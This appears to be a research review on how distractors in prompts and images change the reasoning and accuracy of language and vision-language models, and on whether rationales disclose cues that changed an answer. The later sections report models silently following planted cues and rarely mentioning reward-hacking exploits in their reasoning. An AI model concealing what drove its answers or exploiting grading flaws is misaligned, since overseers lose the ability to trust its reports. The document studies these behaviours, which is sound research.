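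Rodionov and colleagues tested the effect of similarity more directly by replacing Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs. The reasoning traces became slightly shorter, falling from 16,415 to 15,465 tokens for Qwen3.5-27B and from 11,876 to 11,055 for gpt-oss-120b. If mathematical text made the models reason for longer, the traces should have grown back towards their normal length. The lemmas came from the same field as the questions but did not necessarily resemble any particular one, so closer matches might still have a different effect.

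Irrelevant text that closely resembles the question doesn't always produce long reasoning. Gema and colleagues also tested the GSM-IC problems whose added sentences are closest to the question. Longer reasoning did no harm on these problems, and the traces stayed under 1,000 tokens, shorter than when the model had to count two fruits in a prompt that also contained number puzzles. A sentence about a neighbor's age is similar to the question but leaves little to work out, while the number puzzles look like problems that need solving.

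*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating similarity from other influences. The researchers added short texts of about 35 tokens to 6,828 science questions. Every text was on the topic of its question, but some were helpful, some irrelevant and some wrong. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, wrote much longer responses with the wrong texts than with the irrelevant ones. The wrong and irrelevant texts were about the same in topic and length, so neither can explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the models wrote more because they were trying to reconcile conflicting information.

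The wrong texts are not strictly distractors, since they contradict facts needed for the answer. For example, one text accompanying a question about figures of speech defines a paradox as an exaggeration. But some distractors may create a milder conflict by suggesting another way to solve the problem. That explanation would fit the number puzzles, and perhaps the hard negatives in NoisyBench, some of which the researchers designed to conflict with the question.

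### The length of the added text

The amount of text matters in some cases. Rodionov and colleagues found that a few hundred tokens of Shakespeare shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces on MATH-500 by 18%, and that the reduction grew to about 50% as they added more. Length can also affect a model when the extra text has no content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put thousands of blank spaces between the facts of a problem and the question, and accuracy often fell. In two small models, it also fell when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the added tokens. However, they measured accuracy in older models without long reasoning traces, so their results don't show that length alone shortens reasoning.

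Very short additions can affect reasoning length more than thousands of added tokens. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) appended the question "1+1=?" to competition problems, which cut the reasoning on the original problem by 43% in one small model and 49% in another. A harder second question had about the same effect, while an added statement cut the reasoning by only 15% and 8.5%. Even an instruction to be concise cut it by only 23% to 25%.

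A second question changes the task, so it isn't only a distractor. The models may have learned to give shorter solutions when a prompt contains several questions. But the experiment still shows that a few tokens can greatly shorten a trace, and the results from conversations also suggest this. On GPQA Diamond, a single earlier problem and its solution shortened traces more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did in four of Rodionov and colleagues' five models, although the problem and solution must be far shorter than the Shakespeare text.

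The same irrelevant text can have opposite effects on two versions of one model. Adding Shakespeare text shortened the traces of the final reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B from 3,664 tokens to 2,859, but lengthened the responses of the version without reasoning training from 925 tokens to 1,162. Since the added text was the same, how the model was trained must also affect whether its responses get longer or shorter.

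### Doubt, and room to shorten

A more promising idea is that added text lengthens reasoning when it makes the model less certain of its answer, and shortens it when it makes the model more certain. In *Lost in the Noise*, adding more hard negatives increased the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. High entropy suggests uncertainty, and an uncertain model might check its work more. Zhao and colleagues' wrong texts would probably also create doubt. With Shakespeare in the prompt, by contrast, Qwen3-32B reported more confidence in the same reasoning and checked less.

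This explanation is still a conjecture. The studies used different models, and entropy and stated confidence measure different things. No experiment here compared a tempting distractor with a long unrelated one while measuring both doubt and trace length. Even for Qwen3-32B, the added text might have raised confidence without that confidence causing the model to stop earlier.

Differences between the questions may explain part of the contrast. Counting an apple and an orange takes almost no reasoning, so a distractor can hardly shorten the trace. An olympiad trace contains thousands of tokens of checking that a model can leave out. If Gema and colleagues had put their number puzzles at the start of olympiad problems, the traces might have shrunk.

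A clearer test would give one model the same questions, ranging from trivial to hard, and independently vary the added text's length, its similarity to the question and whether it suggests a competing answer. Each condition would need repeated runs. This could show which features of the text matter, but not how they affect the model's internal processing. Rodionov and colleagues do not explain that mechanism, but suggest that the reasoning models' checking behavior may not carry over well to prompts unlike those in their training.

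## What do irrelevant objects and captions do to reasoning about images?

An irrelevant object in a picture can lower a vision-language model's accuracy while its reasoning stays about the same length. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt, however, lengthen the same models' reasoning, just as number puzzles lengthened the reasoning of the language models that Gema and colleagues tested. Both findings about vision-language models come from *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, first posted in November 2025. Its dataset, Idis (images with distractors), has about 277,000 examples built from 7,202 original questions about images.

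### Adding an object without changing the answer

Adding an object to a picture can damage the part needed to answer the question, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt leaves the other sentences intact. The Idis researchers handled this differently in their two tasks. The first task uses 4,050 photographs, each showing one prominent thing, and asks which of nine categories (dog, bird, vehicle and so on) best describes the main object. When the researchers pasted objects onto the photographs, models sometimes noticed the artifacts and wrote in their traces that the picture might be a composite. The researchers therefore used Google's image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to blend the objects into the scene, and instructed it not to modify or cover the main object.

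People then inspected the edited photographs and rejected any in which the target had vanished or was partly hidden, the editor had added the wrong object or one from another category, or text revealed a category. The researchers regenerated 367 of the 48,600 photographs.

The second task uses mathematics problems with diagrams. The researchers added blank space to the right of each image and put distractors there, leaving the original diagram unchanged. For distractors in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible sentences that the solution doesn't need. The researchers gave it the correct answer and told it to check that the answer still held. Each example contains one to four distractors of a single kind.

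| Kind of distractor | In the photographs | In the mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned object | A birdcage near a bird | A second circle next to a circle problem |
| Conflicting object | A birdcage near a vehicle | A quadrilateral next to a circle problem |
| Irrelevant object | A television, clock, umbrella or suitcase | A table of data |
| Text drawn in the image | The name of a wrong category | Handwritten mathematical expressions |
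| Text in the prompt | Not used | Sentences about extra angles, lengths or theorems |

A birdcage suggests that the answer is "bird", which is right if the picture shows a bird and wrong if it shows a vehicle. Some irrelevant objects are therefore close to being cues, although nothing in the picture explicitly indicates which category to choose.

Adding an object to a photograph may also make it unclear which object is the main one, and the listed checks don't cover this. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly answers "fish" for a photograph of a ray, a flat fish. When a tire is added, the trace misidentifies the ray as a sea slug, describes the tire as more prominent, and concludes "vehicle". The question asks about the *main* object, and a person might also hesitate between a small ray and a large tire. In a separate set with pasted objects of controlled size, the four models' accuracy was 1.6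 to 4.6 points lower with large distractors than with small ones, and some of that loss may reflect this ambiguity. The mathematics problems mostly avoid it because the question describes the figure it is about.

### Lower accuracy at about the same length

The researchers tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B. Like Gema and colleagues, they sampled five answers to each question and compared accuracy from the shortest answer to the longest. Added objects lowered accuracy across the whole range of answer lengths but did not extend that range.

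In the photographs, conflicting objects harmed reasoning the most, while aligned objects did little or no harm. In the mathematics problems, the first extra figure caused most of the harm, and further ones added little. Tables of data were the most harmful type of extra figure, perhaps because they look so unlike the geometry diagrams.

To measure length more precisely, the researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 64 times on each photograph. Its responses averaged 397 tokens with one added object, 379 with two, 371 with three and 361 with four. This drop of about 9% would be hard to detect from a single pair of runs, because responses to the same image varied with a standard deviation of 122 tokens.

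The comparison with clean photographs is less reliable because the originals are 224 pixels wide and the edited versions are 1,024. In another test, the researchers found that sharper images gave shorter traces and, up to a point, better accuracy. The higher resolution could therefore have hidden some lengthening, or some loss of accuracy, when the first object was added. It can't explain the results for one to four objects, because the resolution stayed the same while the responses became slightly shorter.

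Irrelevant sentences in the prompt had the opposite effect on length. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote an average of 2,558 words with one irrelevant sentence and 3,181 with four. Sentences in its output that mentioned a distractor accounted for 89% of the increase, or 41% if only the phrases about the distractor are counted.

The same model's traces mentioned the two kinds of distractor at very different rates. These counts all come from the mathematics problems.

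| Distractors | Mentions per trace | Traces with at least one mention | Share of words in sentences with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added figure | 4.7 | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| Four added figures | 4.8 | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| One added sentence | 48.6 | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Four added sentences | 105.6 | 97.3% | 35.7% |

The researchers suggest that a model can copy a sentence from the prompt into its reasoning and keep returning to it, whereas it mostly reads an image once. Their measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes the next one, fit this idea. While the model wrote its traces, about 90% of its attention went to its own earlier text and at most about 2% to the image. These figures cover only direct attention, so they would miss image information that had already spread to other tokens.

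Text drawn in the image had much the same effect as an added object, especially in the mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that whether a distractor appears in the image or the prompt matters more than whether it is made of words. But the handwritten expressions were unrelated to the problem, while Claude wrote the prompt sentences specifically to seem relevant. Some of the difference between image and prompt may therefore come from how relevant the distractors seemed. Drawing the same sentences into the image would separate the effect of placement from that of apparent relevance.

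Visual distraction may be hard to spot in a trace, because about three quarters of the traces for problems with added figures never mention those figures. If a figure led the model to a wrong answer in some of those cases, a reader couldn't tell from the trace. The counts combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often this happened. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites similar evidence that models mention cues pointing to an answer less often when the cues are in images than when they are in text.

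### The distractor attribute ratio

A trace can keep its length and still change its subject. To measure this, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, list the descriptive words and phrases in each trace and sort them by what they described. They then calculated

distractor attribute ratio = (attributes belonging to distractors) / (all attributes)

In one photograph, the target is a musical instrument and the added distractor is a fishing rod. The extracted list has two attributes for the target ("instrument" and "ceramic object") and three for the distractor ("fishing rod", "fishing" and "fish-shaped ornament"). The distractor accounts for 60% of the attributes, and the model answered "fish".

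As the researchers added more objects, the total number of attributes in a trace stayed about the same, but the share belonging to distractors grew. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on photographs with conflicting objects, accuracy was above 97% when that share was below 20% and near zero when it exceeded 50%. In the mathematics problems, accuracy fell to zero once the share passed 40%. Comparing only the lengths of clean and distracted traces would have missed this change.

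The measure partly builds in this relationship, though. For the photographs, the extraction instructions count category names such as "dog" as attributes. A trace that leads to the answer "fish" is likely to contain the word "fish", which raises the ratio whatever caused the model to choose that answer. A model that spends most of its description on fishing would also be unlikely to answer "instrument". The editor was asked to add only a fishing rod to the instrument photograph, so the "fish-shaped ornament" may be the model's description of the instrument.

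The extraction also has some error. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.80 when the researchers changed the extraction prompt, and at 0.79 when they used a different model. That is decent agreement, but all of these scores rely on extraction by a model.

### Do the words in the trace affect the answer?

A high ratio could mean that words about the distractor led to the wrong answer, or that the model had already chosen the wrong answer and described the picture to match. To try to separate these possibilities, the researchers let the model write its full trace, then had it give its final answer immediately. They prevented the answer tokens from attending, in any layer, to the trace's words for either the target's or the distractor's attributes. Accuracy rose when they blocked the distractor's attributes and fell when they blocked the target's.

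The final answer therefore depended on direct access to those words, which the correlation could not show. The researchers take this as evidence that the trace influences the answer more than the answer influences the trace. They may be right, but if the blocked words included category names, blocking them may have hidden a conclusion, such as "vehicle", that the model had already reached from the image and would otherwise have copied from the trace into its answer. Blocking only the descriptive phrases, with the category names left visible, would better test whether the description affected the answer.

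Another experiment also suggests that the reasoning trace influences the answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) began the trace with one false statement about the picture. On photographs, ten models recovered the right answer only half the time on questions they could otherwise solve.

Irrelevant images can also distract a model before it writes anything. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) added whole irrelevant images to questions about a single target image. Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, five extra images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. Five plain black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2, so the content of the images caused about three quarters of the loss. Finding the right image was only part of the problem, since telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had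 lost.

Huynh and colleagues then blocked attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it processed the prompt. The table shows the results of blocking it in nine of the model's 28 layers, in the middle of the network.

| Blocked connection | Answers broken by distraction that it repaired | Surviving answers that it broke |
|---|---|---|
| From the irrelevant images to all text | 47% | 5% |
| From the irrelevant images to everything | 56% | 5% |
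| From each image to the images after it, and from earlier text to images | 10% | 57% |
| From the irrelevant images directly to the position where the answer appears | 3% | 2% |

Much of the interference seems to pass through the model's internal representation of the question. The Idis test blocked access to words in a finished trace, whereas this test intervened before the model had produced any output. The two results are compatible because an image could change how a model represents the question, and so change the description it writes. But if the distraction begins that early, the model may never consider the irrelevant image in a separate step, and so may have nothing obvious to report.

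The Idis paper also tests a prompt that tells models to identify the main object first and reason only from its visual attributes. This prompt reduced the distractor attribute ratio and raised accuracy on the photographs by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead, the reported gains were 1.8 to 4.0 points for birds shown against the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land, but only 0.1 to 1.0 points over all Waterbirds photographs. The lower ratio is ambiguous, because a model told to describe only the bird can stop mentioning the forest without becoming less influenced by it.

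### True annotations that mislead

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but unnecessary annotations to diagrams, charts and other images. These distractors are harder to dismiss than an unrelated object. To build their benchmark, Distract-Bench, the researchers started with 800 questions from three existing benchmarks and made 100 of the edits by hand as examples. For the rest, GPT-5.5 wrote editing instructions and OpenAI's GPT-Image2 carried them out. People checked every image and kept 506.

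One image is a chart of a night's sleep, and the question asks how many complete sleep cycles it shows. The correct answer is four. The edited version adds red arrows and a label saying there are five REM periods, the phases of sleep in which people dream most. Six of the eight models whose responses the paper prints answered five, and most argued that each REM period belongs to a cycle. OpenVLThinker cited the same label but still answered four.

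The table gives the results for all ten models. Its last four columns show how often the models' outputs mentioned the distractor.

| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, distracted (%) | All outputs that mention it (%) | Outputs that mention it and are wrong (%) | Right answers that mention it (%) | Wrong answers that mention it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
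| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 39.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 21.9 | 9.9 | 16.8 | 35.2 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 31.4 | 10.9 | 27.3 | 44.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 19.0 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 32.6 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 21.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8 | 83.6 | 37.5 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 38.9 | 12.8 | 32.2 | 67.7 |
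| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 22.5 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 18.4 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 53.4 |

The five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the base model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered about 20 fewer questions correctly, compared with about six fewer for its base model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, or about 18 fewer correct answers.

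On the same 506 images, the reasoning models kept 5.0 percentage points less of their clean accuracy than the base models when distractors were added, but 1.3 points more on average when the images were blurred or noisy. This suggests that training for reasoning made the models more sensitive to misleading content in particular. It doesn't show that writing out steps caused the extra errors, because the base models received the same open-ended prompt and could write out their steps too. An edit that added only a meaningless mark would have shown how much of the loss came from redrawing the images.

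### When a wrong answer mentions the distractor

Distract-Bench comes with two measures of how often a distractor appears in a model's output. For each of *N* outputs, let *r* be 1 if the output refers to the distractor and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

distraction reference rate = (1/*N*) Σ *r*

harmful reference rate = (1/*N*) Σ *r*(1 − *c*)

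Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If 30 outputs mention the distractor, and 10 of those are wrong, the distraction reference rate is 30% and the harmful reference rate is 10%. Half of the wrong outputs mention the distractor, compared with a quarter of the correct ones.

The harmful reference rate can mislead because it rises whenever a model makes more mistakes. Vision-R1 and its base model both mentioned the distractor in 19.0% of outputs, and Vision-R1 mentioned it in a slightly smaller share of its wrong answers. Yet Vision-R1's harmful reference rate was 11.1%, compared with 8.9% for the base model, because it got more questions wrong. Separate rates of mentioning the distractor in right and wrong answers are therefore more informative.

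All ten models mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The contrast was largest for GPT-5, which mentioned it in 53.4% of wrong answers and 9.1% of right ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models often treat distractors as evidence in their reasoning, which leads them to a wrong answer. The sleep chart looks like an example, but the rates alone can't establish that distractors caused the errors. Hard questions may lead a model to search the whole image, mention everything in it, and still fail for some other reason.

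Many of the wrong answers may have been wrong even without the distractor. GPT-5 gave about 57 wrong answers that mentioned the added material, but it gave only 18 fewer correct answers overall than with the original images. If the distractors had caused all 57 errors, the edited images would also have had to turn 39 wrong answers into right ones.

A few answers counted as errors may be correct. One graph shows a constant function, and the question is whether the function is even, meaning it has the same value at *x* and −*x*. The edit adds a note restricting the graph to *x* ≥ 0. Most of the printed responses correctly reason that a function with no negative inputs can't be even. The benchmark apparently still expects "yes", so it would count these answers as harmful references.

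Even when the distractor caused the error, mentioning it could make the rationale more faithful. A rationale that counts the REM periods may accurately show the model's mistake, like "24 − 9 = 15" in the pens problem. If so, the more troubling cases may be among the 46.6% of GPT-5's wrong answers that never mention the distractor, though many of those are probably ordinary mistakes.

A tester could learn more from the questions that a model reliably gets right on the clean image and wrong on the edited one. The share of its rationales for those edited images that use the distractor would indicate how often the text reports a distraction that changed the answer. The tester would need to analyze some edits separately, because the editing instructions allowed cues that point to a particular wrong option, such as the red oval drawn around a wrong answer in one worked example.

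### Irrelevant captions

A caption can distract a model from an image even if it contains nothing about the answer. To study this, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, needed questions that a model could answer from the image but not from its caption. They had a language model write candidate questions for photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. A strong model then answered each candidate with the image alone, the caption alone, and both. They kept an image question only if the model got it right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. This filter and a matching one for questions about the captions removed about three quarters of the candidates. Two people checked 250 of the remaining questions and found that about 97% met the standard.

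Zhou and colleagues then tested seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly from the image alone but wrongly after they added the caption. The flip rate ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Any added text can unsettle an answer, so they also tried replacing the caption with other text of the same length.

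| Added text | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| The image's own caption | 7.8% |
| The caption of another image of the same type | 5.8% |
| The image's own caption with the words shuffled | 5.6% |
| Filler with no relevant content | 3.6% |

Nearly half of the flips would probably have occurred even with meaningless text. The captions ranked in broadly the same order in every model, with the true caption always the most distracting and the filler the least, so a caption's content also matters.

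Captions also corrected some mistakes. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 128 right answers and gained 107, so its overall accuracy fell by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with pseudo-words, where the average stayed steady although many individual answers changed.

### Which answers will flip?

A model's scores before it sees a caption predict fairly well which answers will flip. The model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the option with the highest one. Zhou and colleagues defined the answer margin as the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, measured with the image alone. If the correct option scores 5.0 and the highest wrong option scores 4.7, the margin is 0.3, and a caption that reduces it by slightly more than 0.3 changes the answer. The same caption would not change the answer if the margin were 3.

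AUROC measures how well the margin predicted which answers would flip. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer that flipped had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so a useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The margin scored 0.87 on the main set and 0.92 on a second set drawn from existing benchmarks. Because the model had answered all of these questions correctly from the image, its margin is the gap between its top two options, which a tester can compute without an answer key.

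The margin shows how easily an answer can change, but the caption also helps determine whether it does. On the same questions, true captions caused about twice as many flips as filler. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that distraction "is decided before the caption arrives".

A further experiment supports the idea that captions more easily change weakly supported answers. When the researchers shrank the images, each model became less accurate from the image alone and more likely to change its answer when the caption appeared. Because each model was compared with itself on the same questions, differences between models can't explain the result.

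Irrelevant images had almost no effect on questions about the captions, but those questions were so easy that the models answered at least 99% of them correctly. On the harder set, five of the seven models were more easily distracted by an image than by a caption, although one of those differences could be due to chance. Models were generally more distractible in the medium they understood less well.

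Newer models are also affected. Zhou and colleagues wrote a small set of captions to tempt readers toward wrong options. For a photograph of straw hats, the caption lists white, blue, green, beige and black, while the question asks for the color of the one hat that differs from the rest, which is red. Gemini 3.5 Flash flipped its answer on 9.1% of the picture questions it could answer and Claude Sonnet 5 on 11.7%, while the open models averaged 27.4%. The set has only 63 picture questions, so the rates for Gemini and Claude amount to about five and seven flips, too few to rank the two models.

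Asking the open models to think step by step raised their average flip rate from 7.6% to 12.0% on the held-out part of the main set, and from 27.4% to 31.8% with the tempting captions. But Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-4.1's answers became more stable when it reasoned first. The open models were much smaller, had at most 256 tokens for their reasoning and answer, and lost 1.5 points on ordinary benchmarks when they worked step by step. Some of the new errors may therefore have come from poor reasoning that had nothing to do with the caption. Zhou and colleagues scored only the chosen options, so it is unknown whether the written steps would have shown which errors the caption caused.

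## Does the explanation say when a cue changed the answer?

Testing whether written reasoning reveals what changed an answer is easier with a cue than with an irrelevant caption. A cue points to one answer, so the tester knows which answer to watch for and what the reasoning should mention.

The disclosure rate is the share of cue-changed answers whose rationale names the cue as a reason. Suppose the pens problem leaves out the sister and begins with a sentence saying that a professor thinks the answer is 15, and a model that would otherwise answer 19 now answers 15. The response would count as disclosure if the model wrote "24 minus 5 is 19, but the professor says 15, so the answer is 15". It would not count if the model wrote "4 boxes of 5 pens is 20, and 20 minus 5 is 15", which misreads the problem and happens to reach the professor's number, or "24 minus 5 is 19. The answer is 15", which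 gives no reason for the change.

### The first tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added cues to the prompts. One cue was a suggested answer, and another was a set of worked examples in which the correct option always came first, which might teach a model to choose the first option. Chua and Evans (2025) recount in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that models such as GPT-3.5 did poorly, justifying the cued answers without mentioning the cues.

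Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions on general subjects and graduate-level science. According to *Lie to Me*, which reuses the six categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the grading. When training increased the use of these exploits, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

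Models without reasoning training do even worse. When a Stanford professor's opinion changed the answer, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Their judge model counted a response only if it indicated that the opinion changed the answer, not if it just repeated the opinion. R1's rate depended heavily on the cue. It was 34% for a long argument in favor of an option, 25% for black squares marking an option, and 6% for a wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply. When a user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

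Training may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek mostly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary models have often used a second model to score the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as such a scorer, and it strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they couldn't test the scoring models that companies used.

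### Correcting for chance

Some answers that change to the cued option would have changed to it without the cue. The cue did not cause these changes, so including their explanations makes the disclosure rate too low. To correct for this, a tester can put a neutral sentence into the same questions and count how often the answer still changes to the option the cue would have suggested.

Let *F* be the number of flips toward the cue, *C* the number expected from the neutral sentence, and *D* the number of flips whose rationale names the cue as a reason. Then

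raw disclosure rate = *D* / *F*

corrected disclosure rate = *D* / (*F* − *C*)

With 40 flips toward the cue, 12 expected from a neutral insertion, and 9 traces naming the cue, the raw rate is 9/40, or 22.5%. Subtracting the 12 expected flips from the denominator gives a corrected rate of 9/28, or about 32%.

The correction assumes that the cue adds its flips to the 12 that would have happened anyway, and that the neutral sentence disturbs the model as much as the cue's extra words do. It also assumes that all nine disclosures belong to the 28 flips that the cue caused, but a model could reach 15 through its own mistake and then write that the professor agrees. If explanations for chance flips mention the cue as often as explanations for the others do, the true rate is still 22.5%. The 32% is therefore the highest rate consistent with these counts if 12 is right, and 12 is only an estimate.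 If the neutral sentence had produced 5 or 19 flips, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected rate would have been 26% or 43%.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, use a related correction. They take the share of all questions on which a model silently follows the cue and subtract the share on which it picks the cued option when no cue is present. If the 40 flips above came from 200 questions, the 31 silent ones would be 15.5% and the 12 expected flips 6%, leaving an excess of 9.5 percentage points. Their baseline is the plain question, so it doesn't account for answers that change only because the prompt contains extra text.

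A tester can also design the experiment so that a smaller share of the switched answers is due to chance. Chua and Evans found that answers switched 1% to 5% of the time without a cue, so they chose cues that produced switches more often, typically 10% to 30% of the time in the reasoning models. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the cued answer, and counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue.

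### Disclosure in 2026

*Lie to Me* is the largest of the recent tests. Young gave 498 questions to 12 open reasoning models. The table shows the results for the five cues that added text, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Cue | What the prompt contained | Flips toward the cue | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A claim that the model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
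| Professor | A Stanford expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in tags | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | A statement that the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | An answer from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young did not correct these rates for chance, which matters most for the weakest cues. The 650 flips for the earlier answer come from about 6,000 trials. If 2% of those trials would have flipped without the cue, the corrected disclosure rate would be up to 44%. A sixth cue, which moved the suggested option to the top of the list, produced 186 flips in about 3% of trials, no higher than the flip rate Chua and Evans found with no cue.

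DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8% in this test, about twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, his judge had a broader standard, and the version of R1 may have changed. With his more lenient keyword pipeline, R1's rate was 94.8%. A disclosure rate therefore means little without knowing the wording of the cue and the instructions to the judge.

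Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In Young's study, rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters had very different rates, 56.3% for QwQ-32B and 81.0% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think.

Dhoot and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, they chose 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer, then put a wrong answer in the metadata. All 11 models followed the cue without mentioning it more often than expected by chance. The excess was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 3 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, or about two questions in 60. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often but was only average at concealing it, so how often a model follows a cue does not predict whether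 its reasoning will mention it.

They then replaced the stated answer with a calculation that produced it, such as adding the positions of two letters in the alphabet and taking the remainder after division by 4. Silent following fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed the cue, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) had predicted that if a model can't work out the cued answer internally, it has to do so in the text, where a reader can see it.

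The prediction doesn't explain everything, because models often wrote out calculations that they could have done without writing. Models may also have followed the harder cues less often just because they were less inclined to. The judge used a different standard for these cues. It checked whether the trace carried out the calculation, not whether the trace gave the cue as the reason for the answer.

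Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at four stages of its training, and there too it was hard to separate naming a cue from relying on it. In the finished model, 76% of the traces counted as concealing the cue still named the planted metadata. Many of them discussed a "success rate" listed in the metadata instead of the planted answer. A judge that accepted these mentions as disclosure would have reported far less concealment.

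All these figures concern the reasoning trace, which a user may never read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 open models in which a cue influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the trace acknowledged the cue. Only the final answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Overall, the final answer acknowledged the cue in about a third of cases.

### Cues for and against the truth

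*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the test to vision-language models. It used 100 questions that ask which of two marked objects in a photograph, such as a pillow and a desk, is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue favoring the correct object and one with the same kind of cue favoring the wrong object. The cues came in matching text and image forms.

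| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written over the photograph |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy with the helpful cues minus its accuracy with the misleading ones. To check that a gap was not due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test. Let *a* be the number of pairs that the model gets right only with the helpful cue, and *b* the number it gets right only with the misleading cue. Then

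χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, χ² is 225/25, or 9, so the cue very probably had an effect.

The pairs in *b* can also be used to estimate noise. A model that does better with a misleading cue has probably changed its answer by chance, and chance should produce about as many changes in the other direction. Subtracting *b* in this example would leave about 15 of the 20 flips attributable to the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues calculated disclosure over all the pairs in *a* without this subtraction, so their rates are probably somewhat too low.

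GPT-4.1 sorted the chains of thought into three groups. It labeled a chain "relied" if the model attributed its answer at least partly to the cue, "discarded" if the model mentioned the cue but indicated that it would have given the same answer without it, and "unmentioned" if the cue did not appear. Only the "relied" group counted as faithful, because the cue had in fact changed the answer.

Four of the 12 models were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. They disclosed cues far more often than the other eight, whose disclosure rates were effectively zero no matter how much the cues affected their answers. The four reasoning models disclosed image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned a box's thickness or an object's left-right position. Some omissions may result from how the reasoning was obtained,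 because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to ask Gemini to write out its reasoning in the answer.

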